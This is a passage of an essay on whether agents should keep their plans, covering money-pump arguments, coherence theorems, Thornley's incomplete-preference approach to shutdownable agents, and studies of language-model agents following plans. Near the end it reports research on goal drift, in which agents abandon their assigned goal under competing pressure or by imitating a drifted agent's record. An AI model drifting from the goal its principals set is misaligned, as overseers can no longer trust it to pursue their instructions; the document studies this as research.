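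Coordination with other people can still give Ruth a reason to keep her plan when thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose that on Thursday the coast is worth 5.2 to her and the city 6. If letting her friend down would lower her utility by more than 0.8, she will go to the coast. A maximizer can accept this, because the friend's disappointment is part of the outcome. But Ruth then has a reason to keep her plan only to the extent that she cares about her friend or expects letting her down to have bad consequences for herself.

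Ruth's friend needs more than this to rely on her. She has to decide on Monday whether to keep Sunday free, and she can't check Ruth's calculations or know how the forecast will change. It would help her to know that Ruth won't reopen the question over a difference of 0.8. An agent that works with slower partners therefore has a use for settled plans even when its own thinking takes no time or effort. Whether Ruth still has reason to keep the plan on Thursday, after her friend has relied on it, is the same problem as in the toxin puzzle.

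An agent has less need of commitment to coordinate its own plans when it can think quickly. Ruth decides on her flight before her hotel because she can't work out everything at once. An agent with enough computing power could rework the flight, the hotel and the dinner together whenever the forecast changed, and only the bookings it couldn't cancel would hold it to the old plan.

Bratman's appeal to self-governance doesn't depend on how fast an agent thinks. But it offers only a slight reason to keep a plan, and that reason doesn't apply to an agent for which governing its own life has no value.

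A designer can test how much an agent's commitment to its plans depends on limited time to think by rerunning the agent with deliberation set to take no time. If the agent then reconsiders every decision, faster processors would gradually have the same effect. To keep it committed, the designer would have to add a rule against reconsidering certain decisions, however fast the agent can think, and accept that it will sometimes miss an improvement it could have found without delay.

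## Can an agent that keeps its plans be exploited?

An agent that keeps its plans may risk more than the occasional missed improvement. According to a well-known argument, someone can lead any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets the argument out roughly like this:

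1. If no utility function represents an agent's choices, the agent is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to support the first step. Thornley examined these theorems and found none that supports it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, proved that a utility function represents an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences must be complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), and they must meet two conditions on gambles, independence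 and continuity. The theorem does not show whether an agent that breaks an axiom will lose money, which is a separate question that philosophers try to answer with *money pumps*.

### Three swaps, three dollars

Suppose Ruth is choosing between three hotels at the coast. A is the most comfortable and the furthest from the beach, C is the least comfortable and the nearest, and B is in between on both counts. When two hotels are at similar distances, she prefers the more comfortable one, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But A is so much further from the beach than C that she prefers C to A, which makes her preferences a cycle.

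She has a room at A. A booking clerk offers to exchange it for a room at C for a dollar, then C for B for another dollar, and then B for A for a third dollar. She accepts each time because she prefers the new hotel by more than a dollar. She ends up back at A, having paid three dollars. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a similar story about a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each exchange of contracts and ends by handing back the original.

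The trick works because Ruth treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers are coming, and that the clerk will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then see that if she accepted B, she would go on to pay for A and end up there three dollars down. She would rather stay at C, one dollar down, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second. The clerk has hardly exploited her, since she has paid a dollar for a hotel she prefers to the one she started with.

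A plan protects her only if she keeps it. Suppose she plans to swap twice and stop at B. If she reconsiders there, she will pay another dollar to return to A, which she prefers, and will have lost three dollars in all. If she is resolute, as Edward McClennen recommends, she will stay at B, having lost two. No plan is best by her preferences, since for each hotel there is another she prefers. But she can still rule out paying to end up back at A, because she could have the same room for free by staying there.

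### Paying to be left alone

Gustafsson describes another series of offers, the *Upfront Money Pump*, which exploits agents with foresight. Ruth again has a room at A. The clerk tells her that he will make no offers if she pays him a dollar. If she doesn't pay, he will offer to swap her room for one at B, and if she refuses that, for one at C. Both swaps are free. She could keep her room at A without paying by refusing every offer.

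She reasons backwards again. If she refused B, she would accept C, because she prefers it to A. But she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Not paying therefore gets her B. She would rather have A and be a dollar poorer, so she pays. A longer series of the same kind could cost her over a million dollars. She would do better here if she ignored the future. She would then see no point in paying for a room she already had, turn down B, and accept C for free.

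If Ruth is resolute, she can plan to refuse all three offers and then carry out that plan. She keeps A and her dollar. But when the clerk offers her C, she has to turn it down, although she prefers it to A.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

An agent can violate the axioms without having cyclic preferences. Thornley imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent, the added dollar would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make it prefer that pot. Instead it has a *preferential gap*, which makes its preferences incomplete. Such gaps matter because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

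Suppose Ruth has the egg and feels this way about the album. A dealer offers to trade her the album for the egg, and then to trade the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she already had. Her preferences don't force her to make them, though. If she looks ahead, she can see that accepting the album might leave her with the egg and a dollar less, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg, so if she is cautious, she refuses the first swap.

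Gustafsson turns this caution against her. The dealer now makes four offers in turn, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. He will leave her alone for $1.
2. He will leave her alone for $2.
3. He will swap the album for the egg.
4. He will swap the album for the egg and $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the album and a dollar less, so she would cautiously take the album at the third. That makes the second offer a choice between paying $2 to keep the egg and getting the album, and she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she could end up paying $2 and won't get anything she prefers to keeping the egg for $1, so she pays the dollar.

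Thornley's answer is a policy, in both Bratman's sense and the everyday one, of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If Ruth follows it, she won't buy the egg back after swapping it for the album. Faced with the four offers, she knows that she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and won't pay for the album after refusing it for free, so she has no reason to pay the dealer at the start.

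This policy never makes her choose against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because she likes it less than X. Forbidding Y would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then she would like Z less than X too, and with foresight she wouldn't have turned down X. If she doesn't know which offers are coming, this guarantee fails. She may like every available option less than something she has already refused, and then the policy rules them all out.

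| How Ruth chooses | Three hotel swaps | Paying to be left alone | Egg, album, egg | The dealer's four offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the future | A, $3 down | C, nothing paid | Perhaps the egg, $1 down | Perhaps the album, $1 down |
| Predicts her later choices | C, $1 down | A, $1 down | The egg, nothing paid | The egg, $1 down |
| Adopts a plan and keeps it | A for nothing, C for $1 or B for $2 | A, B or C, nothing paid | Egg or album, nothing paid | Egg or album, nothing paid |

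Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the policy into a formal rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent finds the plans that its current preferences allow, and chooses one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof doesn't cover cyclic preferences, so it doesn't apply to Ruth's choice of hotels.

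In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude instead that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be maximizing utility. Thornley objects that they consider only agents that refuse a swap whenever it looks worse by any one of several utility functions. Suppose the dealer offers Ruth the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. If she refuses the first swap because she doesn't prefer the album, she never gets the dollar. She misses it by keeping what she has, not by keeping a plan, since she could have planned to make both swaps.

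### Can a lost option still count?

Gustafsson's case against resolute choice rests on a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. When the clerk offers Ruth C for A, she can reach only those two hotels, and she prefers C. The economist Peter Hammond used a stronger principle in his case for expected utility, on the grounds that acts matter only for their consequences, which come after the choice.

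A defender of resolve has to explain how Ruth can rationally turn C down. Gustafsson considers several explanations:

- *She still prefers C but refuses it.* Then she is choosing against a preference that already takes account of everything she cares about.
- *Adopting the plan changed her preferences.* Then she escapes by giving up her cycle, which is what the money-pump argument told her to do.
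- *Adopting the plan left her unable to accept C.* Then she had a further option at the start, that of tying her own hands. Hammond had pointed this out, and Gustafsson adds that she won't take this option if it costs enough.
- *She cares about keeping her plans*, either directly or through a higher-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies, as Broome does, that having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it.

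The philosopher David Gauthier defended the first of these. Without a plan, Ruth would have paid a dollar, so she does better by planning to refuse every offer and then doing so. Gustafsson answers, citing Bratman, that by the last offer, C has replaced paying the dollar as the alternative, and she prefers C.

Planning theory therefore defends Ruth's preference cycle no better than bare resolve does. By the last offer she obviously prefers C, and Bratman thinks an agent must reconsider when the advantage is obvious. His no-regret condition, which lets Ann stop at one beer, doesn't help either, because someone who prefers C to A won't regret having taken C. As in the toxin case, she then can't rationally settle on the plan. This seems right, since the problem comes from her preferences and a theory of intention doesn't need to justify them.

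It does better with the egg and the album. Once Ruth has settled on the album, the dealer's offer to sell back the egg conflicts with her plan and isn't an improvement, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. An agent with a filter would discard the offer. Gustafsson discusses a similar view, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to, and objects that deviating wouldn't be irrational. That may be right, but keeping the plan isn't irrational either, and an agent that keeps it doesn't lose the dollar.

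Gustafsson also argues that Ruth was wrong to accept the album, even if she was certain to keep it. If she bought the egg back, her two choices together would be irrational. By separability, the second choice wouldn't be irrational, so the first would be. But whether her first choice is rational can't depend on what she does later, so it is irrational even if she keeps the album. This is hard to believe, because Ruth has swapped one treasure for another, has no regrets, and knows that she won't swap back. It seems more reasonable to doubt one of the principles than to find fault with her.

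Keeping a plan could help even an agent with orderly preferences. Suppose Ruth gets a dollar for every round she stays in a game, but if she never stops, she must return all her winnings and pay a penalty. Gustafsson suggests that she should decline to play. Any plan to stop after, say, a million rounds would be arbitrary, and when she got there she would have no reason to stop. If Ruth were resolute, she would stop as planned and keep a million dollars.

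Plan-keeping has its own weakness, though. Suppose a hotel knows that Ruth won't reconsider her booking over an extra charge of less than $5. It can add a $4 charge, and if she judges each change separately, it can add another the next day. To protect herself, she has to track the total.

### Utility over whole histories

Any agent counts as an expected utility maximizer if we assign utility 1 to every complete history in which each of its actions is one it might actually take at that point, and 0 to all other histories. Under this assignment, Ruth maximizes expected utility even when she pays three dollars to end up where she started. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same is true of an "agent" that does nothing at all.

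If any history can have any utility, the claim that capable agents will maximize utility is true, but we can't use it to predict what they will do. We also can't show that the clerk has exploited Ruth, because she got the history she ranks highest.

The claim has content if utilities are assigned only to what Ruth ends up with, but then she is a counterexample. She sometimes chooses the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg, so the two would need equal utility. The album and the egg minus a dollar would need equal utility for the same reason. But she always chooses the egg over the egg minus a dollar, so the egg would need a higher utility. No utility function can meet all three conditions, yet Ruth never loses the dollar because she follows Thornley's policy.

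Gustafsson takes a middle position. He counts two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having kept a plan. This gives the claim content, but, as he acknowledges, it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Even if that judgement is right about people, it doesn't tell us how a machine will behave, because a designer could train a machine to keep its plans whether or not doing so is rational.

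### Must capable machines become maximizers?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as a norm for AI. They think the replies by Thornley and Petersen put pressure on separability itself, and so on the claim that rationality requires the axioms. They add that for many utility functions no agent could compute the coherent choices in a reasonable time, and that knowing a system maximizes some utility function reveals little about its goals. As an alternative, they suggest systems whose preferences are complete within each context but not across contexts. (Thornley has proposed something similar for shutdown.)

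The argument from preferential gaps against separability can be reversed, since someone who is sure of separability can conclude that the gaps are irrational. The point about computation seems stronger, because it applies to any real machine. But it shows only that a machine will fall short of perfect maximization, and an approximate maximizer might behave much like a perfect one.

Another worry is that an agent following Petersen's rule might come to act as if its preferences were complete. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic argues that this happens at the very start, when the agent picks one of several acceptable plans and from then on acts as though it had preferred that plan all along. Petersen replies that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again, so a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. This is a good reply if the agent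 faces many separate choices, but it is less reassuring if the agent makes a single plan for everything it will ever do, because then it never gets to choose again.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) sets aside the question of whether resolute choice is rational. For someone designing an artificial agent, the only question is whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and clearly it can. So money pumps give such an agent no reason to complete its preferences.

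This answers the claim that capable agents *must* become maximizers, but they still might. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random between two options, and notes that ordinary training can produce agents that always choose the same action in the same state. By that definition, their preferences are complete. An agent might therefore lose its preferential gaps through ordinary training, even if nobody ever offers it a bad trade.

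## Do language-model agents keep to their plans?

Thornley takes it as clear that an artificial agent can make a plan and stick to it. A BDI program can, because its designers wrote code that takes the next step from its stored plan. Many newer agents run on language models, which learn to continue text, and they have no such code unless someone adds it.

### A plan made of text

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program called the *scaffold* sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far, which together make up the model's *context*. The model continues this text with an action, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If the agent has a plan, it is normally part of the context. Some agents save their plans in a file, but the file affects the model only once its text is back in the context.

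Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe one version of this in detail. Before each action, their model can write a new plan, which replaces the old one in the context. If it writes only an action, the old plan stays. The model chooses its next action *a* with probability

```
π(a | c, p)
```

where *p* is the current plan and *c* is the rest of the context. The plan makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but no separate part of the agent rejects an action that conflicts with it. In IRMA, by contrast, the filter discards most incompatible options before the agent weighs them.

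In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call a language-model agent's plan "advisory" and expect its influence to weaken as the context fills up with error messages and file contents. Suchman's view of plans as resources for action fits these agents rather well.

### Planning at every step or only once

In a popular design called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before every action. In another, Plan-and-Act, it plans the whole task at the start and repairs the plan when something goes wrong. ReAct is roughly like the cautious agents of Tileworld and Plan-and-Act like the bold ones, except that a language model's plans often contain mistakes.

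Paglieri and colleagues varied how often the model Llama 3.3 70B planned, using 100 random seeds in each of two environments. One was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The other was a search task in which the agent moves between the nodes of a network to find a target and sees only nearby connections. In both environments, planning at intervals worked better than planning at every step or never planning. The table gives the results for Crafter. A token is a word or part of a word.

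| How often the agent plans | Average score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The differences in score are small, but they count against the view that commitment only saves time. Both environments wait while the model thinks, so planning takes no time away from acting. Yet the agent that planned at every step scored lower than the one that planned every four steps, despite writing more than three times as much.

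Paglieri and colleagues think that frequent planning makes an agent unstable. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step was the most likely to go back to the node it had just come from. (The agent that never planned also went back often.) They describe the effect with a formula:

```
cost of instability = k × frequency of planning × (1 − average quality of plans)
```

They don't calculate this cost, but the formula implies that it would be zero for an agent whose plans were perfect, however often the agent planned. A better planner should therefore have less to gain from leaving its plans alone. Bad deliberation may also have held back the cautious agent in Tileworld when planning took no time.

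Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network task the more it planned, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need plans. On Crafter, it did badly when it planned at every step, partly because it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its reasoning. Some of the harm from frequent planning may therefore come from the format rather than from changing plans.

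### Teaching a model when to plan

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work well, since it tended to plan either at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first taught it to imitate 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward.

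The trained agent scored 0.387 on Crafter, compared to 0.298 for an agent that went through both stages without plans. It also scored slightly higher than the larger model's best result while writing 85% fewer tokens. The gain from planning depended on the first stage. When the model skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, the version that could plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 of the version that never planned.

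Another language model judged how the trained agent treated its plans. The agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. Those figures were up from 16% and 35% before reinforcement learning. Even after training, about two in five plans were neither completed in that time nor replaced for a good reason.

Written plans may also matter less as the agent improves. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent for the tokens it spent on planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that it had learned to do some of the planning without writing it down, in which case its written plan is only part of what guides it.

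They also replaced the agent's plans with plans written by a person, which directly tests whether plans control what the agent does. One sequence of four plans was to look for iron, find a place for a crafting table and a furnace, put them close together, and then make an iron pickaxe and mine a diamond. The agent got the diamond, which it never did when it wrote its own plans. Another sequence was to fight a skeleton and then seal itself inside a cave for the night. Models that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning followed such plans less reliably.

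This is good evidence that a plan can control the trained agent's behaviour, since a different plan led to different actions. But the diamond run took about 20 attempts, and the examples are too few to show how reliably the agent follows a person's plan.

### Planning beyond what the agent knows

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how far ahead an agent should commit to a plan when it can't see the whole map. In one of the paper's two domains, the agent has to collect a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows which room the coin is in but not how the rooms are connected.

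A *conservative* agent uses only what it has read in the task or observed, so it might plan only as far as the next unexplored room. An *aggressive* agent guesses the missing connections and plans the whole route to the coin. If the simulator rejects one of its moves, it replans from its current location.

The aggressive agents therefore keep a route only until part of it fails, so they are not blindly committed. Even this commitment comes from the scaffold, which executes the planned moves without consulting the model until one fails. In about 20% of the planning rounds, an aggressive agent entered a different room from the one in its plan and carried on with the remaining moves. Almost all of these rounds ended with the simulator rejecting a later move. Kinny and Georgeff's most effective agent noticed at once when its target disappeared, but these agents may not notice that they are lost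 until they try to use a door that doesn't exist.

The table gives the average number of failed attempts and calls to the model per problem. Some of the aggressive agents also received statistics about the rooms, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

| Model | Conservative | Aggressive, no statistics | Aggressive, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failures, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failures, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failures, 2.47 calls |
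| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failures, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failures, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failures, 2.51 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 failures, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failures, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failures, 2.62 calls |

Every agent in the table solved at least 99 of the 100 problems. Without statistics, the aggressive agents failed far more often and saved few calls. With statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents but still failed about one and a half times per problem.

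This comparison favours the aggressive agents in two ways. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems, so the statistics were exactly right, and did not give them to the conservative agents. A conservative agent that used the statistics only to decide which door to try first might also have saved some calls. Part of the aggressive agents' advantage may therefore come from better information rather than from committing to a longer plan.

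The other domain is a household with five rooms, where the agent must move an object from one room to another. Here an agent can use common sense about where people keep things. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 2.83 failures and 3.81 calls when it planned aggressively, and 1.33 failures and 5.69 calls when it planned conservatively. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception, making slightly fewer calls when it planned conservatively, but it attempted only ten problems with each method.

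Huang and colleagues also tested agents in which the language model describes the situation in a formal language and a conventional planner works out the moves, much as STRIPS would. In the household, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B failed more often with the conservative version of this design than with the aggressive one. In the coin game, the aggressive version treated the statistics almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a likely connection into its description after observing that it didn't exist. This is a failure to update a belief, which no theory of commitment supports, although it resembles persistence.

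Another of their agents starts out aggressive and becomes conservative after a certain number of failures. With this rule and statistics, DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.01 failures and 2.71 calls in the coin game, about a third fewer failures than the fully aggressive agent and slightly more calls. A designer who can't tell in advance whether an agent's guesses will be good could use a rule like this to limit the damage from bad ones.

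### Following an instructed plan

Programming agents often receive a plan from their designers. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing faults in real software, with four different models. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They compared this with seven variations:

- no plan at all;
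- the plan without reproduction, or without validation;
- the plan with extra testing, or with a summary of the changes at the end;
- the plan with patching before reproduction;
- the standard plan repeated every five steps.

They measured compliance by combining three scores between 0 and 1:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carries out, and order is the share that it first reaches in the right relative order. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

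High compliance could mean that the agent is following its plan, or that the plan describes what it would have done anyway. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, followed the standard plan closely, but it went through most of the same phases in the same order when it had no plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still generally reproduced the bug first. An agent that kept exactly to the standard order would get an order score of 0.75 under this plan, and Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others.

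So Devstral-small seems to follow the standard plan mostly out of habit. The plan did make some difference, though. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase than with no plan.

A plan can help even an agent that doesn't follow it closely. All four models fixed fewer faults without the standard plan, and DeepSeek-R1 fixed far fewer, although it had followed the plan less than the others. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. This is less certain for DeepSeek-R1, because under some of the altered plans it kept writing commands in a form the scaffold couldn't read, in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 when it added a summary. These failures show that the model was fragile, but they reveal little about how it uses a plan.

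Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy faults whose descriptions already showed where they were, and it followed the plan more closely on harder faults. Following the plan could also do harm. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 faults that it had failed to fix with one, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect test for the fault, and the model then kept trying to write a patch that would pass it.

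Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept the agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. Holton's smoker also has to remind himself of his resolution, whereas the agent depends on the scaffold for its reminders.

Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of faults, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. This supports the idea that familiar tasks make agents look more faithful to their plans than they are, though the result is based on only 31 faults.

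### Following its own plan

An agent might keep more closely to a plan it wrote itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models declare a plan for each task and then act in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in their context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order. Extra actions between steps didn't count against the agent.

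| Tasks | Runs that kept to the declared plan, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more.

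Some of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can deviate. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step as declared would keep to about 37% of plans averaging four and a half steps and 23% of plans averaging six and a half. The figures for DeepSeek-V4 are 37% and 21%, so it may be no less likely to carry out each step of a longer plan. Gemma-4-26B falls from 50% to 5%, a much steeper drop than a constant chance per step would produce.

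These percentages are also rough. On a sample of 100 household runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.35. Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is apparently hard, even with the whole record available.

Leaving out a step isn't always a failure of commitment. If an agent plans to look for a mug in three drawers and finds it in the first, it should skip the other two, as a planning agent of Bratman's kind would. A strict check of its actions against the plan would still count this as a departure.

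### Putting the plan outside the model

A designer who wants an agent to keep to its plan can store the plan outside the language model. In a BDI hybrid, a conventional program keeps the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, chooses the next step, and decides when to drop an intention. The language model is used for particular tasks, such as suggesting plans or interpreting what the agent observes. It can't abandon the plan just by writing something else, although it can still carry out a step badly.

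Some of the evidence for this kind of design comes from researchers who don't use BDI terms. Oota and colleagues built four *executors*, programs that control how a model makes and carries out its plan:

- a *predefined* executor follows a complete plan without changing it;
- a *sequential* executor carries out one step at a time and revises the rest if necessary;
- a *hierarchical* executor divides the task into subgoals and hands each one to a separate worker;
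- a *search* executor carries out several candidate plans and has a judge choose the best result.

The sequential executor resembles Payne's general loop, and the predefined executor resembles the early version he corrects. The table shows the share of household tasks each design completed.

| Design | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
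| ReAct, plan in the context | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Predefined | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Sequential | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Hierarchical | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Search | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Adding a plan to the context made little difference, but every executor did better than ReAct. The search executor's scores were the highest, but they overstate the benefit of enforcing a plan because it gets several attempts at each task. It still beat three ReAct runs with the same judge by 0.12 to 0.38.

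The predefined executor allows no changes to the plan, so it is the most direct test of holding a model to one. It improved on ReAct with a plan by only 0.08 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.01 for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the benefit for these two models therefore came from being able to revise the plan, divide up the task or try several plans. Gemma-4-26B gained far more from the predefined executor, perhaps because it did so badly when it had to choose every action itself.

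An executor can also keep steps in order without finishing them. The hierarchical executor completed every step of its plan in only 30–41% of household tasks. When it failed to, the usual reason was that the plan needed more actions than were available. When models chose which executor to use, their choices did no better than random choices made in the same proportions.

These experiments support storing a plan outside the model. They don't test the parts of a BDI agent that matter most for commitment, such as a filter on new options or an explicit rule for dropping an intention. A fair test of a BDI hybrid would have to compare commitment strategies using the same model and tasks.

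### Drift from the goal

An agent can also gradually move away from the goal it was first given, which its plan was meant to serve. This is called *goal drift*. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over long runs. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context.

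Follow-up work in March 2026 found that more recent models largely resist direct pressure to change their goal. But they often drift from it when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted, and they continue that agent's behaviour even though their original instructions haven't changed.

In this inherited drift, the agent imitates the earlier actions in its context, even though they don't fit its goal and give it no new reason to abandon that goal. A person who took over a colleague's half-finished work might make the same mistake, but she could ask whether the colleague had been doing the right job.

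The success of human-written plans on Crafter may depend on the same feature of language models. Ruth's plan guides her because she settled the question on Monday, whereas Paglieri's agent can follow a plan that someone else put in its context, without having settled anything itself. This makes the agent easy to steer, but its own plan may have no more authority over it than any other text in its context.

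The agent still behaves in some of the ways an intention is supposed to make it behave: it keeps a plan for several steps, acts differently when the plan is different, and sometimes replaces the plan for a good reason. In this functional sense it has a limited form of commitment, which it acquired through training. Huang's aggressive agents are committed only as whole systems, because the scaffold stops the model from reconsidering between moves. Devstral-small follows the standard plan mostly out of habit, since it behaves in much the same way without a plan.

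None of the four studies of planning tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may keep to their plans better. An experimenter could test whether an agent gives its own decisions any special weight by letting it choose between two equally good plans and then replacing the chosen plan in its context with the other one. If the agent followed the substitute as readily as its own choice, even with the record of its decision still in the context, then the plan's position in the context would explain the agent's behavior better than its decision would. If it noticed the change and went back to the plan it had chosen, that would be better evidence of commitment than any of these studies has provided.

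## Are plan-governed agents easier to predict?

If an agent keeps to its plan, others can use the plan to predict what it will do. They may need to know only the plan and the conditions under which the agent will reconsider it, whereas to predict a maximizer they need to know its utilities, its beliefs and the options its search has found.

### A three-dollar discount

Suppose Ruth's friend wants to meet her on Friday and has to choose whether to wait at the station or the airport. The train costs $80 and the plane $92, and both tickets are refundable. Ruth would pay $10 extra for the plane because it is faster, so the train is better by $2. On Wednesday the airline cuts its fare by $3, which makes the plane better by $1.

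If Ruth is a maximizer, she switches to the plane. Her friend could predict this only if she knew about the discount and quite precisely how much Ruth values speed. If the friend thought the plane's extra speed was worth $8 to Ruth instead of $10, she would expect Ruth to stay with the train and would wait in the wrong place. She would also be wrong if Ruth had found a cheap coach that the friend had never heard of.

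Now suppose Ruth has settled on the train and will reconsider only if the train is cancelled or another fare falls by more than $20. The discount is too small to make her reconsider, so she takes the train. Her friend can predict this without knowing how much Ruth values speed.

This advantage lasts only until Ruth reconsiders her plan. If the train is cancelled, the friend can predict that Ruth will reconsider, but not whether she will fly, take the coach or stay at home. To predict that, the friend needs the same information about Ruth's values and options as for a maximizer. A maximizer is also easy to predict when one option is much better than the others. If the plane cost $300, the friend could be badly wrong about Ruth's preferences and still wait in the right place.

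Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, applies the argument to agents built on language models. He writes that commitment "creates predictability and reduces thrashing", or switching between plans without making progress. He recommends that a system carry out an adopted plan unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk. How much this helps an observer depends on how specific the triggers are. An agent that watches its surroundings gets new evidence all the time, so knowing that it reconsiders on new evidence helps an observer predict very little, much less than knowing a specific rule like Ruth's $20 rule.

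### How much of the plan survives

Even when an agent revises its plan, the old plan may still be a fairly good forecast. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, studied how much of an old plan survives in the new one. Their measure of the distance between two plans counts the actions removed and the actions added:

```
distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan
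```

Suppose Ruth's trip has ten steps. If she replaces two of them with two others, the distance is 2 + 2 = 4. If she replaces seven, it is 7 + 7 = 14. A friend with a copy of the old plan would still be right about eight steps in the first case, but only three in the second.

Fox and colleagues compared two ways of getting a new plan when the world or the goals change. *Replanning* starts from scratch, while *plan repair* adapts the old plan. Their repair method, based on the automated planner LPG, kept plans more stable than replanning did and could produce them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) summarises the result as getting new plans faster and with fewer revisions.

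Replanning can change much of a plan even when little has gone wrong, because a planner that starts from scratch doesn't favor the old steps. If two routes are about equally good and share only three steps, it may return either one. Repairing the old plan avoids this. It also saves work for anyone who has already checked the old plan for safety, since she has two new steps to check instead of seven. But the repaired plan may be worse than one found by starting again.

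This is only indirect evidence for the prediction argument, because both methods make plans and neither is a continuous maximizer. A maximizer could also keep its plans stable if its utility function penalised changes.

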